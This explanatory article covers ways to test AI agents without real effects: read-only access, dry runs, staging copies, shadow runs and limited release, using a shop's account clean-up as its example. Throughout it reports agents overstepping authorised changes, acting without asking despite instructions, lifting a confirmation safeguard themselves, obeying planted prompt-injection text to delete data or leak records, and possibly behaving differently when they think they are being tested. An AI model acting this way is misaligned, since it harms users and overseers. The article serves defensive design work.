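# Dry Runs, Staging Environments and Read-Only Modes for AI Agents

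## Why let an agent act without real effects first

In a test run, an AI agent works on its task while its operators prevent or contain the real effects of its actions. They might give it read-only access to a live system, have it preview a command, or have it work on a copy or a simulation. Software engineers have long tested their own programs this way, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Agents are harder to test than programs, mainly because nobody can read an agent's steps before it takes them.

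### The agent loop and an example

An "agent" here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, choosing each step from the results of the last. The model only produces text. To call a tool, such as one that searches a table, runs a command or sends an email, it writes the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, and an ordinary program carries out the call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, divides the loop into five steps. First, the model receives the request and a description of its tools. Second, it responds with text, tool calls or both. Third, the program runs the calls and returns the results. Fourth, the model responds to those results, and the cycle repeats until a response contains no tool calls. Fifth, that response goes to the user as the result.

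GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the company's Copilot command-line agent. On every pass the model receives the whole conversation so far, including all earlier calls and their results, so an odd result at step two is still in its input at step twenty.

Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to remove inactive accounts from the customer database and email their owners. The agent can read and change the database and send mail from the shop's address. It finds the dates of each customer's last login and last order, decides that two years without either counts as inactive, and gets 1,240 matches. It then deletes those accounts and emails their owners.

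This task could go wrong in several ways. The manager never said what "inactive" means. Some customers order by phone and never log in, and perhaps nobody enters phone orders in that column, so they could look inactive. Deleting an account may also delete its order history, which the bookkeeper needs, if the database is set up that way. If the agent deletes the accounts first, it will lose the customers' email addresses.

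The live database and the mail account are part of production, the live systems and data that real people depend on. A side effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the agent's own conversation, so the deletion is a side effect but the query isn't. The emails are external effects, which are side effects that leave the operator's own systems and can't simply be undone. A rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change, might undo the deletion, but restoring last night's backup would also erase today's orders.

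Designers of agent tools have begun to write these distinctions down. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools into four classes: pure tools compute a result from their arguments alone, read tools look without changing anything, write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and destructive tools make irreversible changes. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, has had similar labels since March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool's maker can mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world, and an unlabeled tool counts as the worst case on all four. The labels are hints, and software should distrust them unless they come from a trusted source. Each label also applies to a whole tool rather than a particular call, so it helps little with a command line that can list files or erase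 them.

### Why not simply let it act?

For most tool calls, it is probably sensible to take the simpler approach of keeping a backup, letting the agent act, and relying on it to try to fix any errors it gets back. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of the sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human who approves actions.

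Those figures need careful reading because a Claude model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not tell which ones were simulated. The sample also counts individual calls, so a coding session with hundreds of file edits outweighs an agent that does its damage in one call. The shop's agent might make a handful of harmless queries before the one call that sends the emails, and its share of irreversible calls would still look acceptable.

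An agent also needs to see an error before it can correct itself. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied actions that go wrong without raising an error. In a set of 640 code edits over 224 files, edits that gave their position by line number corrupted 99.1% of files once the text had shifted by a single line. Edits that gave their position by quoting the surrounding text returned an error instead of corrupting the file. For shell commands, a simple check before execution caught 95.8% of invalid commands but wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones.

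Even when every command works and the agent does what the user wanted, it can also make changes the user didn't authorise. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and elsewhere tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. For each task, they listed in advance exactly which changes the user had authorised. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in about half of those, someone outside the organisation could see it. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, which checking only the goal would have missed.

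Much of this overstepping comes from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject. On such requests, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask. Without the ambiguous tasks, they still overstepped in 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal. The researchers built traps into every task, so these are not rates for ordinary office work, and they counted breaches of permission, which may or may not do any harm. Overstepping was about twice as common when the target was linked to other records, or the evidence was spread across several tools, as when the target or evidence stood alone. The pattern is still a concern for the shop, because "inactive" is ambiguous and the accounts have orders attached.

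### Where the practice comes from

The phrase "dry run" comes from American fire companies, which raced each other at tournaments. The Wordorigins entry *dry run* (2023) reprints the rules from an 1887 tournament in upstate New York: a team of fifteen to seventeen men ran 300 yards with a hose cart, attached the hose to a hydrant, laid 300 feet of it, broke a coupling and screwed on the pipe, ready for water. A wet run also used water. World Wide Words' *Dry run* gives the same origin and rejects two others, one about dry stream beds and one about bootleggers scouting a route. By 1941 US soldiers were using the phrase for firing practice without ammunition, and for rehearsals generally. Even the original dry runs left some faults untested, since a company could presumably win one with a leaking hose.

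Programmers borrowed the term "dry run" for a preview option in command-line tools. A clear example is rsync, a program that copies files between machines and can also delete files at the destination that no longer exist at the source. Its manual calls the delete option dangerous if used incorrectly and recommends trying it first with the dry-run option, which makes no changes and lists what a real run would do. According to the manual, this list should exactly match the one from a subsequent real run, barring deliberate trickery and system failures, and any other difference is a bug. The rest of the output may differ. For instance, the count of bytes sent is too small because a dry run sends no file data.

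Larger software projects move a change through several environments before it reaches users. In the classic sequence, programmers write the change on a development machine, run checks on it in a test environment, let the customer try it in an acceptance environment, and then install it in production, where people depend on it. Many teams also keep a staging environment, a separate copy of production's software, settings and sometimes data. Even then, cautious teams release the change to a small fraction of users first and watch for problems.

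### Why agents need more than scripts do

Suppose a programmer at the shop writes a twenty-line script for the clean-up. It can contain branches (if the account has an unpaid invoice, skip it), but a colleague can read them all before the script runs. A preview works well for a program like this because the program can compute its list of changes before making them.

An agent has no list of steps written in advance. In a worked example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. The edit depended on what the agent had found in the earlier steps.

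This makes it awkward to withhold an effect, because the next step's input was going to depend on it. Suppose the shop's operators intercept the deletion, do nothing, and return a message that 1,240 accounts are gone. A careful agent checks and finds all 1,240 still there, so it tries again, looks for another way to delete them, or gives up and reports a fault. None of these reactions would have happened in production, and the operators may never see the emails, which were the part they were worried about. Refusing the call openly causes a similar problem. According to Anthropic, when the program denies a tool call, the model gets a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. A good test run therefore has to keep its simulated effects consistent over many steps, which a script's preview rarely has to do.

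One way around this is to have the agent write a script, then preview the script. This helps when the task can be planned in advance, but it gives up the agent's ability to react, which is often the reason for using an agent.

An agent can also act differently from one run to the next on the same task. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking things up. The models averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per question. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave older models simulated tools for jobs such as scheduling and email. Across repeated runs, the sequence of tools was fairly stable, with a similarity of 0.87 where 1 means identical. The arguments passed to the tools overlapped less, at 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of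 the time.

Yagubyan found that the variation in arguments was mostly harmless, because it was in things like the wording of a search. This probably doesn't carry over to the shop, where the deletion's argument is the cut-off date, which decides who loses an account. Neither experiment involved changes to a real system, so how much agents vary there is unknown. But a single clean test run is only one sample of what the agent might do. Repeating the run is of limited help, because some mistakes are stable. Of the errors Mehta recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% fell on questions where ten runs took at most two different paths.

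### From looking to acting

Five arrangements are in use. Four of them should let no change at all reach production, and they differ in how much of the task the agent can play through; limited release lets a few real changes happen. With the shop as the example:

- In read-only mode the agent has access to the real system with the power to change it removed. It can learn which accounts match which definition of "inactive" on today's data. It cannot learn what a deletion would set off, since it never makes one.
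- A dry run is a report of what an action would do, produced without keeping its effects. The agent can learn that its command would delete 1,240 accounts and 9,000 linked orders. It cannot learn how its later steps would go with those records really gone, or anything about effects that the preview doesn't cover, such as the emails.
- On a copy, such as a staging environment, the agent can delete the accounts, run into the real software's errors and carry on from the changed state. It cannot learn about whatever the copy lacks, which might be yesterday's orders, the load of live traffic, or the customers.
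- A simulated environment is a stand-in whose responses come from written code or a model and not from the real software. The agent can play the task through to the end there, down to an angry reply from someone whose account it deleted. It cannot learn about quirks of the real database that the simulation leaves out.
- Limited release is real action confined to a small share of cases, with a rule for stopping. From twenty accounts the agent and its operators can learn how the real database, the mail service and actual customers respond. They cannot learn much about rare problems, or about ones that appear only at scale, such as a mail provider that blocks the shop after a thousand messages.

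In a shadow run, the agent receives real requests and proposes what to do, and the operators record its proposals without carrying them out.

Test runs that reveal more about how an agent would act for real also tend to be able to do more harm, so choosing among these methods means weighing the two. *Cordon* (2026), a design for holding back an agent's changes until someone can check them as a whole, surveys agent safeguards and finds much the same tension. Early checks can block an effect before it does damage, while later ones can inspect more of what the agent did but may come too late for anything irreversible.

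Running an agent is rarely completely harmless, even in read-only mode. Customers' details pass into the model's context and perhaps into logs, and an inefficient query can slow the shop down for everyone. How much a copy or simulation reveals depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely its responses to the agent's actions match those of production. It also depends on whether the agent behaves there as it would in production, which it may not do if the model thinks the run is a test.

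Although making a test safer often makes it less realistic, a careless set-up can be both unsafe and unrealistic. If a shop's staging copy holds last year's data and a working mail password, the agent picks the wrong accounts and emails real people. Whether a staging copy is worth the effort depends on how much harm a real mistake would do. Correcting the spelling of one customer's name, for example, would rarely justify building a copy of the shop.

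## Read-only access and shadow runs on live systems

Before the shop's agent deletes anything, the manager could let it search the live customer database and report which accounts it would remove. The agent then works from current data rather than a copy that may be out of date. How safe this is depends on what would happen if the agent tried to write to the database anyway.

### What stops a write

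The weakest safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it not to change anything. This depends entirely on the model's compliance, so it fails whenever the model misjudges a command or follows someone else's instructions. For example, the office agents in *Task Success Is Not Enough* often ignored their instructions to ask about ambiguous requests.

A safeguard that the model can lift by itself is hardly better. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for deleting notes that ran only if the call contained a confirmation flag. They also planted text that the agents would read, which asked them to delete an extra note. In one set of runs, the planted text never mentioned the flag, but the tool's description did, and the models set the flag themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts.

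Labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive have an effect only if the host, the application that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, acts on them. Yao and colleagues read the source code of 41 open-source hosts to trace their default behavior. Seven ask the user before ordinary calls, though one of them, VS Code, doesn't ask before calling tools marked read-only. Another 32 have no approval step. In all 39, labeling a tool destructive made no difference.

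Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from a public registry in July 2026, and 26.0% had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and fully labeled all of them. Without that publisher, the unlabeled share was 47.2%. Missing labels are at least easy to handle, because a host can follow the protocol and treat unlabeled tools as unsafe.

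Wrong labels are worse. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Careless labeling can have the same effect, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises application builders to check a tool's description against its behavior before a model sees it. Yao and colleagues estimate that if every host asked for the user's approval except for tools labeled read-only or non-destructive, the tool would still run unapproved in 5.4% of pairings between a destructive tool and a host, because it was wrongly labeled. Including the destructive tools that their automatic search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

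A company that runs its own tool servers can check the labels itself and build rules on them.

A filtered tool list is stronger than a label because the host removes the write tools before giving the model the list. GitHub offers a similar read-only mode for its own tools, and about 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers. Someone still has to sort the tools correctly into read and write, and one general-purpose tool makes the filter ineffective. For example, an agent with a command line can delete files even without a delete tool.

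Coding agents need a command line for most of their work, so their read-only modes have to restrict it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the operating system to enforce the limits. *Sandbox*, a 2026 guide from OpenAI, explains that these limits also cover any program that the agent's commands start. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter setting for unattended runs, in which Codex can only read and never asks for approval. When approvals are on, the mode's protection depends on how carefully the approver checks each request, and users can have a second model do the approving.

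The operating system can't restrict a tool that runs on someone else's server. Codex relies on such a tool's labels to decide when to ask for approval, so a mislabeled remote tool could presumably still write during a read-only session.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a plan mode that is useful for catching a bad plan early but doesn't guarantee read-only access. In this mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes. The program blocks edits to source files until the user approves the plan, but shell commands still run. As of November 2026, a classifier (a separate model that reviews actions) checks these commands by default, except for some drastic deletions that have their own rules. If the classifier is unavailable or the user has switched it off for planning, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. In interactive terminal sessions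 where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, neither the classifier nor the approval requirement applies, and the block on edits isn't guaranteed. Approving the plan ends the mode, and one of the approval options lets the agent continue without routine prompts.

The shop would do better to set the limit in the database. A programmer can create a database role, a login with its own set of rights, that can read the customer tables but not insert, update or delete anything. If the agent sends a deletion, the database rejects it, regardless of the model's reasoning or the tool it used.

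A role like this covers only one database, so the agent may still be able to send email. Many databases also let programmers store functions that run with their owner's rights, so a query that looks like a read can change data by calling one. The agent might also find a login with more permissions. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which the agent's working folder contained a file with the production database's password, so read access to the folder could amount to write access to the database. The cloud version of Codex avoids this problem by removing secrets before the agent starts work.

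A read replica is the strongest of these options. It is a second database server that continuously receives changes from the main one and accepts no writes from its users, so even a stored function can't change the data there. It also keeps the agent's queries off the main server, which a role doesn't do. But its data can lag by seconds or, under heavy load, much longer, so the agent might list a customer who has just placed an order. The replica still contains real customer details, and it doesn't protect the main server's data if the agent can also log in there.

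### Sorting tools into reads and writes

Anyone who filters or labels tools has to decide which ones only read. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, classified the 69 tools in AgentDojo by hand from their descriptions before running any experiments. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents doing office, chat, travel and banking tasks resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read. Forty-four of the tools were local reads, which look at the user's own data, such as mail, files and bank data, and have no outward effect. Another 24 wrote something or acted on the outside world. Shavit classed the last tool, which fetches web pages, separately as an external read.

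The purpose was to reduce false alarms from a program that checks an agent's calls. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into an "intent graph," a plan listing the tools the task needs, the arguments they may take and which steps must come first. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan. On 76 test tasks, the check cut successful attacks from 45.7% of runs to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of tasks with no attack.

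Many of the false alarms were lookups that the plan had left out. When Shavit let local reads through unchecked, the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call fell from 31.1% to 23.2%. Attacks reached their harmful step, defined as the first malicious call that isn't a local read, in 2.0% of runs, the same as before. But attack success measured by the first malicious call of any kind rose from 3.3% to 11.4%, because many attacks begin with a local read such as a mailbox search. Shavit added the harmful-step measure after noticing this. The measure seems reasonable for attacks that need a later write or an outside call to do damage, but it assumes that local reads are harmless, so it can't be evidence that they are.

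Also allowing the web-page tool raised harmful-step success from 2.0% to 5.8%. To fetch a page, the agent sends a request to the site's operator, and the page's address can contain data. If the address includes a customer's email and phone number, the operator receives both, even if the page is blank. Requesting some addresses also triggers an action, such as cancelling a subscription. The returned page may contain instructions from an attacker.

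By default, Codex answers web searches from a cached index that OpenAI maintains, rather than from live pages. This should keep requests from reaching the pages' owners, and it makes arbitrary live content less likely to reach the model. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. In an account of how it runs Codex, OpenAI says its own set-up takes web fetches only from the cache.

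The sorting applies only to particular tools in a particular deployment, and an attack could get past it by using a misclassified tool. The attack rates come from old logs of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A much simpler defense came close in the same benchmark. When a model picked the relevant tools before the agent started, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs and the agent completed no fewer tasks. This may be the better place to start for an operator who only wants to limit what an agent can reach.

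### What can go wrong when an agent only reads

An agent that can't write to a database may still disclose its contents. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol maintainers use this idea to argue that risk depends on the whole session, since the safety of an email search tool depends on what else the agent has. Removing the write tools doesn't eliminate the combination if the agent can still fetch web pages.

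Data can leak through a channel that doesn't look like a tool. Van hamme and colleagues modeled a developer who runs an online booking platform with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can use a command line, email and the production database. In one scenario, a customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and puts them into the address of an image in its reply to the developer. The developer's Telegram app fetches the image automatically, which sends the records to the attacker without the developer clicking anything.

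It is hard to keep instructions out of what an agent reads when reading is its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an email inbox is both material for the agent to read and a source of hostile instructions. In the note-deleting experiment, a read-only tool that listed the user's notes returned the planted request along with the titles. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never carried out the extra deletion, but the other four models did so in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 of 240 for Gemma 4 to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini.

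These were low-cost models, and stronger ones may do much better. In a small live pilot by Shavit, GPT-5.2 encountered planted instructions in 20 runs and followed none of them. This result is encouraging, but 20 runs with one style of attack can't rule out an attack success rate of several percent.

A properly enforced read-only mode would block the unwanted deletion. But planted text can still affect the agent's report. If someone has written "account closed at customer's request" in a notes field, the agent may put that customer on its list, and the manager may then delete the account by hand.

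An agent can overload a database even with a read-only role, because the role still allows heavy read queries. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists overwhelming a database with inefficient or repeated queries among the risks of agents. This can happen without an attacker, since an agent may write a bad query and retry it when it times out. *MATRA* gives the example of a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that makes ten billion rows, and everyone else who uses the database has to wait. Time limits, a cap on connections and a check of each query's estimated resource use would help.

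Some reads also change state. Opening an email can mark it as read, so the employee who should have answered it passes over it. A one-time link stops working after the agent opens it. In many job queues, fetching a job removes it. Often nobody thinks of these as writes, because the tool's name begins with "get" and the change happens in a system the tool's author didn't consider.

*MATRA* scores several of these risks with and without safeguards. The scores reflect analysts' judgment, not measurements of harm. The analysts rate each risk's likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, then combine the two ratings into a score of up to 9.

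| What goes wrong | Default score | Safeguard | Score with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent corrupts booking or invoice records by mistake | 6 | Read-only database role | 3 |
| Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | 9 | Limits on query time, cost and connections | 3 |
| An attacker obtains customers' records | 9 | Container without network access | 9 |
| An attacker obtains customers' records | 9 | The same container, a list of permitted email recipients and filtered replies | 3 |

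The corrupted records come from a request similar to the shop's. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out "unpaid" when it writes the command. Damage occurs only if the agent writes a wrong command and the database carries it out. The analysts rated a wrong command moderately likely and, by default, its execution highly likely. They took the lower rating as the overall likelihood. A read-only role makes execution unlikely, so the score falls to 3. It also prevents the cancellations the developer wanted, so someone else would have to make them.

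These ratings also depend on debatable choices. The analysts rated the impact of the corrupted records as high because deliberate tampering would be that serious, but they rated an accident to the same records as moderate. With the moderate rating, their scale would give a drop from 4 to 2. The more useful result in the table is probably that a safeguard lowers the score only for the kind of harm it blocks. The container had no effect on the leak because the email tool and the Telegram reply both work outside it.

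### Shadow runs

Read-only access shows what the agent finds, but the manager also wants to know what it would do. For customers who write to the shop, a shadow run could work like this:

1. A customer asks the shop to close an account. The system sends the request to an employee and a copy to the agent.
2. The agent looks things up in the live data. When it calls a tool that writes or reaches outside, the program records the call and its arguments but doesn't run it. With AgentDojo's tools, the 44 local reads would run and the program would hold back the other 25.
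3. The employee handles the request as usual, without seeing the agent's proposal.
4. Later, someone compares the two.

The agent should see the data as it stood when the employee began, which may require a snapshot. If the agent starts after the employee has finished, the account is already closed and the agent can read the right answer from the database. If it starts much earlier, it may miss a phone call that changed what the customer wanted.

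Comparing the agent's proposals with the employee's also takes judgment. Two emails can differ in every sentence and be equally good, while two deletion commands that differ by one digit affect different customers. Since the employee can be wrong too, it makes sense to have another person judge the disagreements without knowing which proposal came from the agent. This still won't catch mistakes that the agent and the employee both make, such as closing an account with an unpaid invoice because neither looked at the invoices.

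A shadow run also needs a human decision to compare with the agent's. The manager wanted an agent because nobody at the shop was going to review 1,240 inactive accounts by hand. The manager could still sort a random sample of 50 accounts and compare the results with the agent's list. That would probably reveal the problem with phone orders, if the manager looked at more than the login dates.

Hospitals test prediction models in much the same way, using what they call silent trials. The model scores current patients while doctors treat them without seeing the scores, and researchers later compare the scores with what happened. The method suits forecasts because a hidden forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. However, treatment can still make a warning look like a false alarm, if a patient the model flagged recovers because the doctors also noticed the danger.

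This problem is much worse with an agent, because its proposals are actions, and what happens next depends on the human's actions instead. Suppose the agent would have refunded a customer, but the employee offers a replacement. The customer replies to that offer, so nobody finds out what would have happened after a refund. The data shows the consequences of the agent's choice only when it matches the employee's, and those are the cases where the operators had the least reason to worry.

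Disagreements between the agent and the employee add up quickly over several steps. If the agent agrees with the employee on 95% of steps and the steps are independent, it agrees on every step of a ten-step case only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). In the other 40% of cases, they disagree at some step, and from then on the record no longer shows the situation the agent would have faced.

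After the agent's first write, the operators have a few options. They can stop there, which gives a clean comparison of one decision but leaves the rest of the task untested. They can return a made-up success message, but the live database won't match it when the agent checks. Or they can show the agent what the employee did and ask for its next step. This covers the whole case, but the employee's actions replace the agent's at each step, so an agent that makes a small error and then builds on it would look better than it is.

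The replayed logs in Shavit's study have the same weakness. When the checking program would have blocked a call, Shavit assumed that the attack had been stopped or the harmless task had failed, although a real agent might have found another way to complete either one. Shavit says the replay therefore makes the check look more secure and less practical than it would be in use. The pilot with GPT-5.2 was supposed to lead to live tests that would settle this, but the agent ignored every attack even without the check, so the check had nothing to prevent.

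A shadow run is still a good way to test whether the agent understands requests, picks the right records and tries to do anything alarming when given real inputs. It can't show how customers would react to the agent's emails. Finding that out requires sending them, perhaps to a few customers in a limited release.

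## Dry runs: previewing an action without performing it

A shadow run would record the shop agent's deletion command, but it wouldn't show how many accounts the command would delete or whether the database would accept it. A dry run is meant to show such things before any change becomes permanent. How much it shows depends on how far the software gets with the command before stopping. Some only record the text of the call, while others make the change in the real database and then undo it.

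### How far different dry runs go

The simplest dry run logs the call, as a shadow run does, and returns a placeholder such as "done". LNATION's *Claude::Agent::DryRun* (2026), an open-source module for building agents on Claude, works roughly this way. It blocks file edits and any shell command that might change something, shows a preview of each blocked call, and lets file reads and web searches run normally.

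Someone reading a log like this can spot an email addressed to the wrong person, but can't tell how many accounts a deletion would match, because the dry run hasn't queried the database. The module also lets custom tools run for real by default, since it can't detect which of them write data. The shop's deletion tool would probably be a custom tool, so the "dry run" would delete the accounts unless a programmer had added the tool to the list of those to block. The documentation warns users not to rely on the module for security.

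Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers dry runs that check whether it would accept a call. AWS's *Testing your permissions* describes the version for its encryption-key service, which checks the caller's permissions and the form of the parameters, then stops. It always returns an error. One error code means that the real call would have succeeded, and others indicate a missing permission or a bad parameter. An agent that doesn't know this convention might mistake the good result for a failure and look for a workaround. These calls also cost as much as real ones and count toward the same usage limits. AWS's *dryRun* describes another option that checks only permissions. AWS is still adding dry runs to more services. Its data-streaming service got one on September 1, 2026, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026).

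In the shop's case, such a check would confirm that the agent has permission to delete customers and that its command is valid, but it would also pass a valid command to delete every customer.

In a dry run, Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, processes a request up to the point of saving the result. The server fills in default values, validates the result, applies any checks and automatic edits that the operators have added, and returns the object it would have saved. An older version ran on the user's own computer and missed every rule applied only on the server, as Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains. The same release improved a command that shows only the differences between the live object and the proposed one, which are much easier to review than the whole object.

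According to its current documentation, Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent with a read-only login can't do one. The request must also set the dry-run option to "All". If the agent includes the option but leaves out the value, the server makes the change the agent meant to preview. Deletions are hard to preview because other programs may do clean-up work before the object disappears, and a dry run stops before that work begins.

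Users of Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, describe the servers, databases and networks they want, and Terraform works out the steps to produce them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the real objects, compares it with the written description, and lists the changes that would make them match. This can expose consequences the user didn't ask about. For instance, an agent might edit one setting of a database, and the plan might show that Terraform can change the setting only by destroying the database and building a new one.

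A Terraform plan is still a prediction. It can't show that the cloud provider will run out of capacity while the plan is being applied, and it leaves out anything that Terraform doesn't manage. Users can speed up planning by skipping the step that reads the real objects, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be wrong.

The most thorough dry run of the shop's deletion would run it in a database transaction and then undo it. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole. A program can open a transaction, run the agent's command, record what happened, and then always roll back. Because the command runs on the real database with today's data, it also triggers any rule that deletes a customer's orders along with the account. The report would therefore list the 9,000 linked orders as well as the 1,240 accounts, while a query that only counted inactive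 accounts would miss the orders.

Rolling back restores only the database. If deleting an account also makes the database call an outside service, the rollback won't undo that call. Some commands can't be previewed this way. In MySQL, dropping or altering a table automatically commits the open transaction. The agent could also send a commit command itself, so the program has to reject those. Databases can postpone some checks until the commit. A dry run never commits, so the program should force those checks to run early. While the transaction is open, it locks the deleted rows, so a customer who tries to place an order from one of those accounts may have to wait.

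### Staged mode in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has built a dry run into GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product in public preview since June 2026 that lets an agent do recurring work on a software project, such as sorting bug reports. The agent has read-only permissions by default (GitHub, 2026). When it wants to post a comment or file an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks), it calls a tool that writes the request to a file. A separate job with write permissions later checks the file and makes the changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists "stage and vet all writes" among the company's four security principles and assumes that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't.

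In staged mode, the agent does its full analysis, but the second job produces a preview instead of making the changes. The preview includes the title, text, labels and assignees of a new issue, or the edited lines of a proposed code change. GitHub's *Staged Mode* recommends triggering the workflow with a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the agent's instructions, and repeating until the output looks right. Users can also stage only one kind of output, such as code changes, while the workflow still posts comments.

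With this design, an agent's staged run should closely resemble a live one, because even in live operation the agent only files requests and finishes before anyone carries them out. This is an advantage over intercepting the agent's calls. The drawback is that the agent can never react to the results of its own writes.

Staged mode also has gaps. If a team adds its own job, such as one that sends a chat message, that job has to check a staging flag itself. If the programmer forgets the check, the job sends the message even in staged mode. Some previews also give little detail. The preview for closing a proposed code change shows only which change would be closed, so the reviewer has to look it up to judge whether closing it makes sense.

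The recommended routine also ends by turning staged mode off and running the agent again. The agent then writes new comments and issues that nobody has previewed. Staged mode is therefore a way to test a workflow, and a good preview shouldn't count as approval of the next run's output.

### When one step depends on another

Suppose the manager wants the agent to email the inactive customers before deleting their accounts. The agent plans to create a mailing list, add 1,240 addresses to it, and send a message to the list. The first call would normally return the new list's number, which the second call needs. If a dry run only logs the first call and returns "done", no list is created and the agent gets no number to use in the second call, so the rest of the preview is a poor guide to what a real run would do.

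Kubernetes has the same difficulty because each request changes only one object and a dry run saves nothing. If an agent previews creating a namespace (a named group of objects) and then previews putting a program into it, the second preview fails because the namespace doesn't exist. The server returns an identifier for the previewed object, but according to the documentation, the real object's identifier will probably be different.

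One remedy is to invent plausible answers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes Snowglobe, a simulator for testing customer-service agents in which the model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls. The simulator needs no database. It works from a partial description of the customer's data and a set of rules about how the tools' data fit together, so that each answer agrees with the earlier ones. For the shop's mail service, it might answer that list 17 has been created and later that the list has 1,240 members. The agent can then continue to the end of the task. But the answers can't show whether the real service accepts 1,240 addresses at once, and the paper leaves testing the tools themselves to other methods.

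A placeholder makes it clearer that a value isn't known yet. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), an agent can give a record that doesn't exist yet a temporary ID and use that ID in later requests. The job that performs the writes then replaces the temporary ID with the real number. This works when later steps only need to refer to the record, but not when the agent has to read something that only the real service can supply, such as the number of addresses the service rejected.

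A temporary overlay can answer some of those reads. It stores the agent's simulated writes and combines them with the live data whenever the agent reads it. After a simulated deletion of 1,240 accounts, the overlay holds their account numbers. When the agent checks its work, the program searches the real database and removes those accounts from the results. Reproducing the deletion's side effects is harder. Unless the overlay also applies the rule about linked orders, the agent will find 9,000 orders that belong to no account and may try to fix them. Totals and sorted lists must also reflect the simulated writes.

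Inside a rollback-only transaction, the database does this work itself, because each transaction can see its own changes and their consequences. However, records can stay locked while the agent reasons. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a web browser, puts a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. At that speed, a twenty-step task would lock the shop's customer records for 100 seconds to five minutes, which may be tolerable at night but probably not during a sale. Working on a separate copy avoids the locks, and some designs let operators commit the copy's changes later.

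Rolling back seems best for a short task in one database. Placeholders suit tasks that mostly create records, and invented answers make more sense for testing how an agent handles a conversation.

### When the preview is out of date

A preview describes the system at one moment. If the manager reads it the next morning, some of the inactive customers may have logged in overnight. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks something and then acts as though it were still true. There is little research on such faults in language-model agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counted two papers.

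*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two, manually examined the reference solutions to the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed. These are only opportunities for error, because the tasks didn't include an actual change between the two calls.

They then tried three defenses with GPT-4o. Rewording the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions, but only 14% of the agent's own vulnerable sequences. Merging two calls into a single tool had a larger effect, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in a set of chat-app tasks. With all three defenses, the share of executed runs containing the vulnerability fell from 12%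 to 8%. They say little about why so few executed runs counted as vulnerable when nearly all the plans did, so the drop is hard to interpret. Merging tools also doesn't help when a person takes several hours to review a preview.

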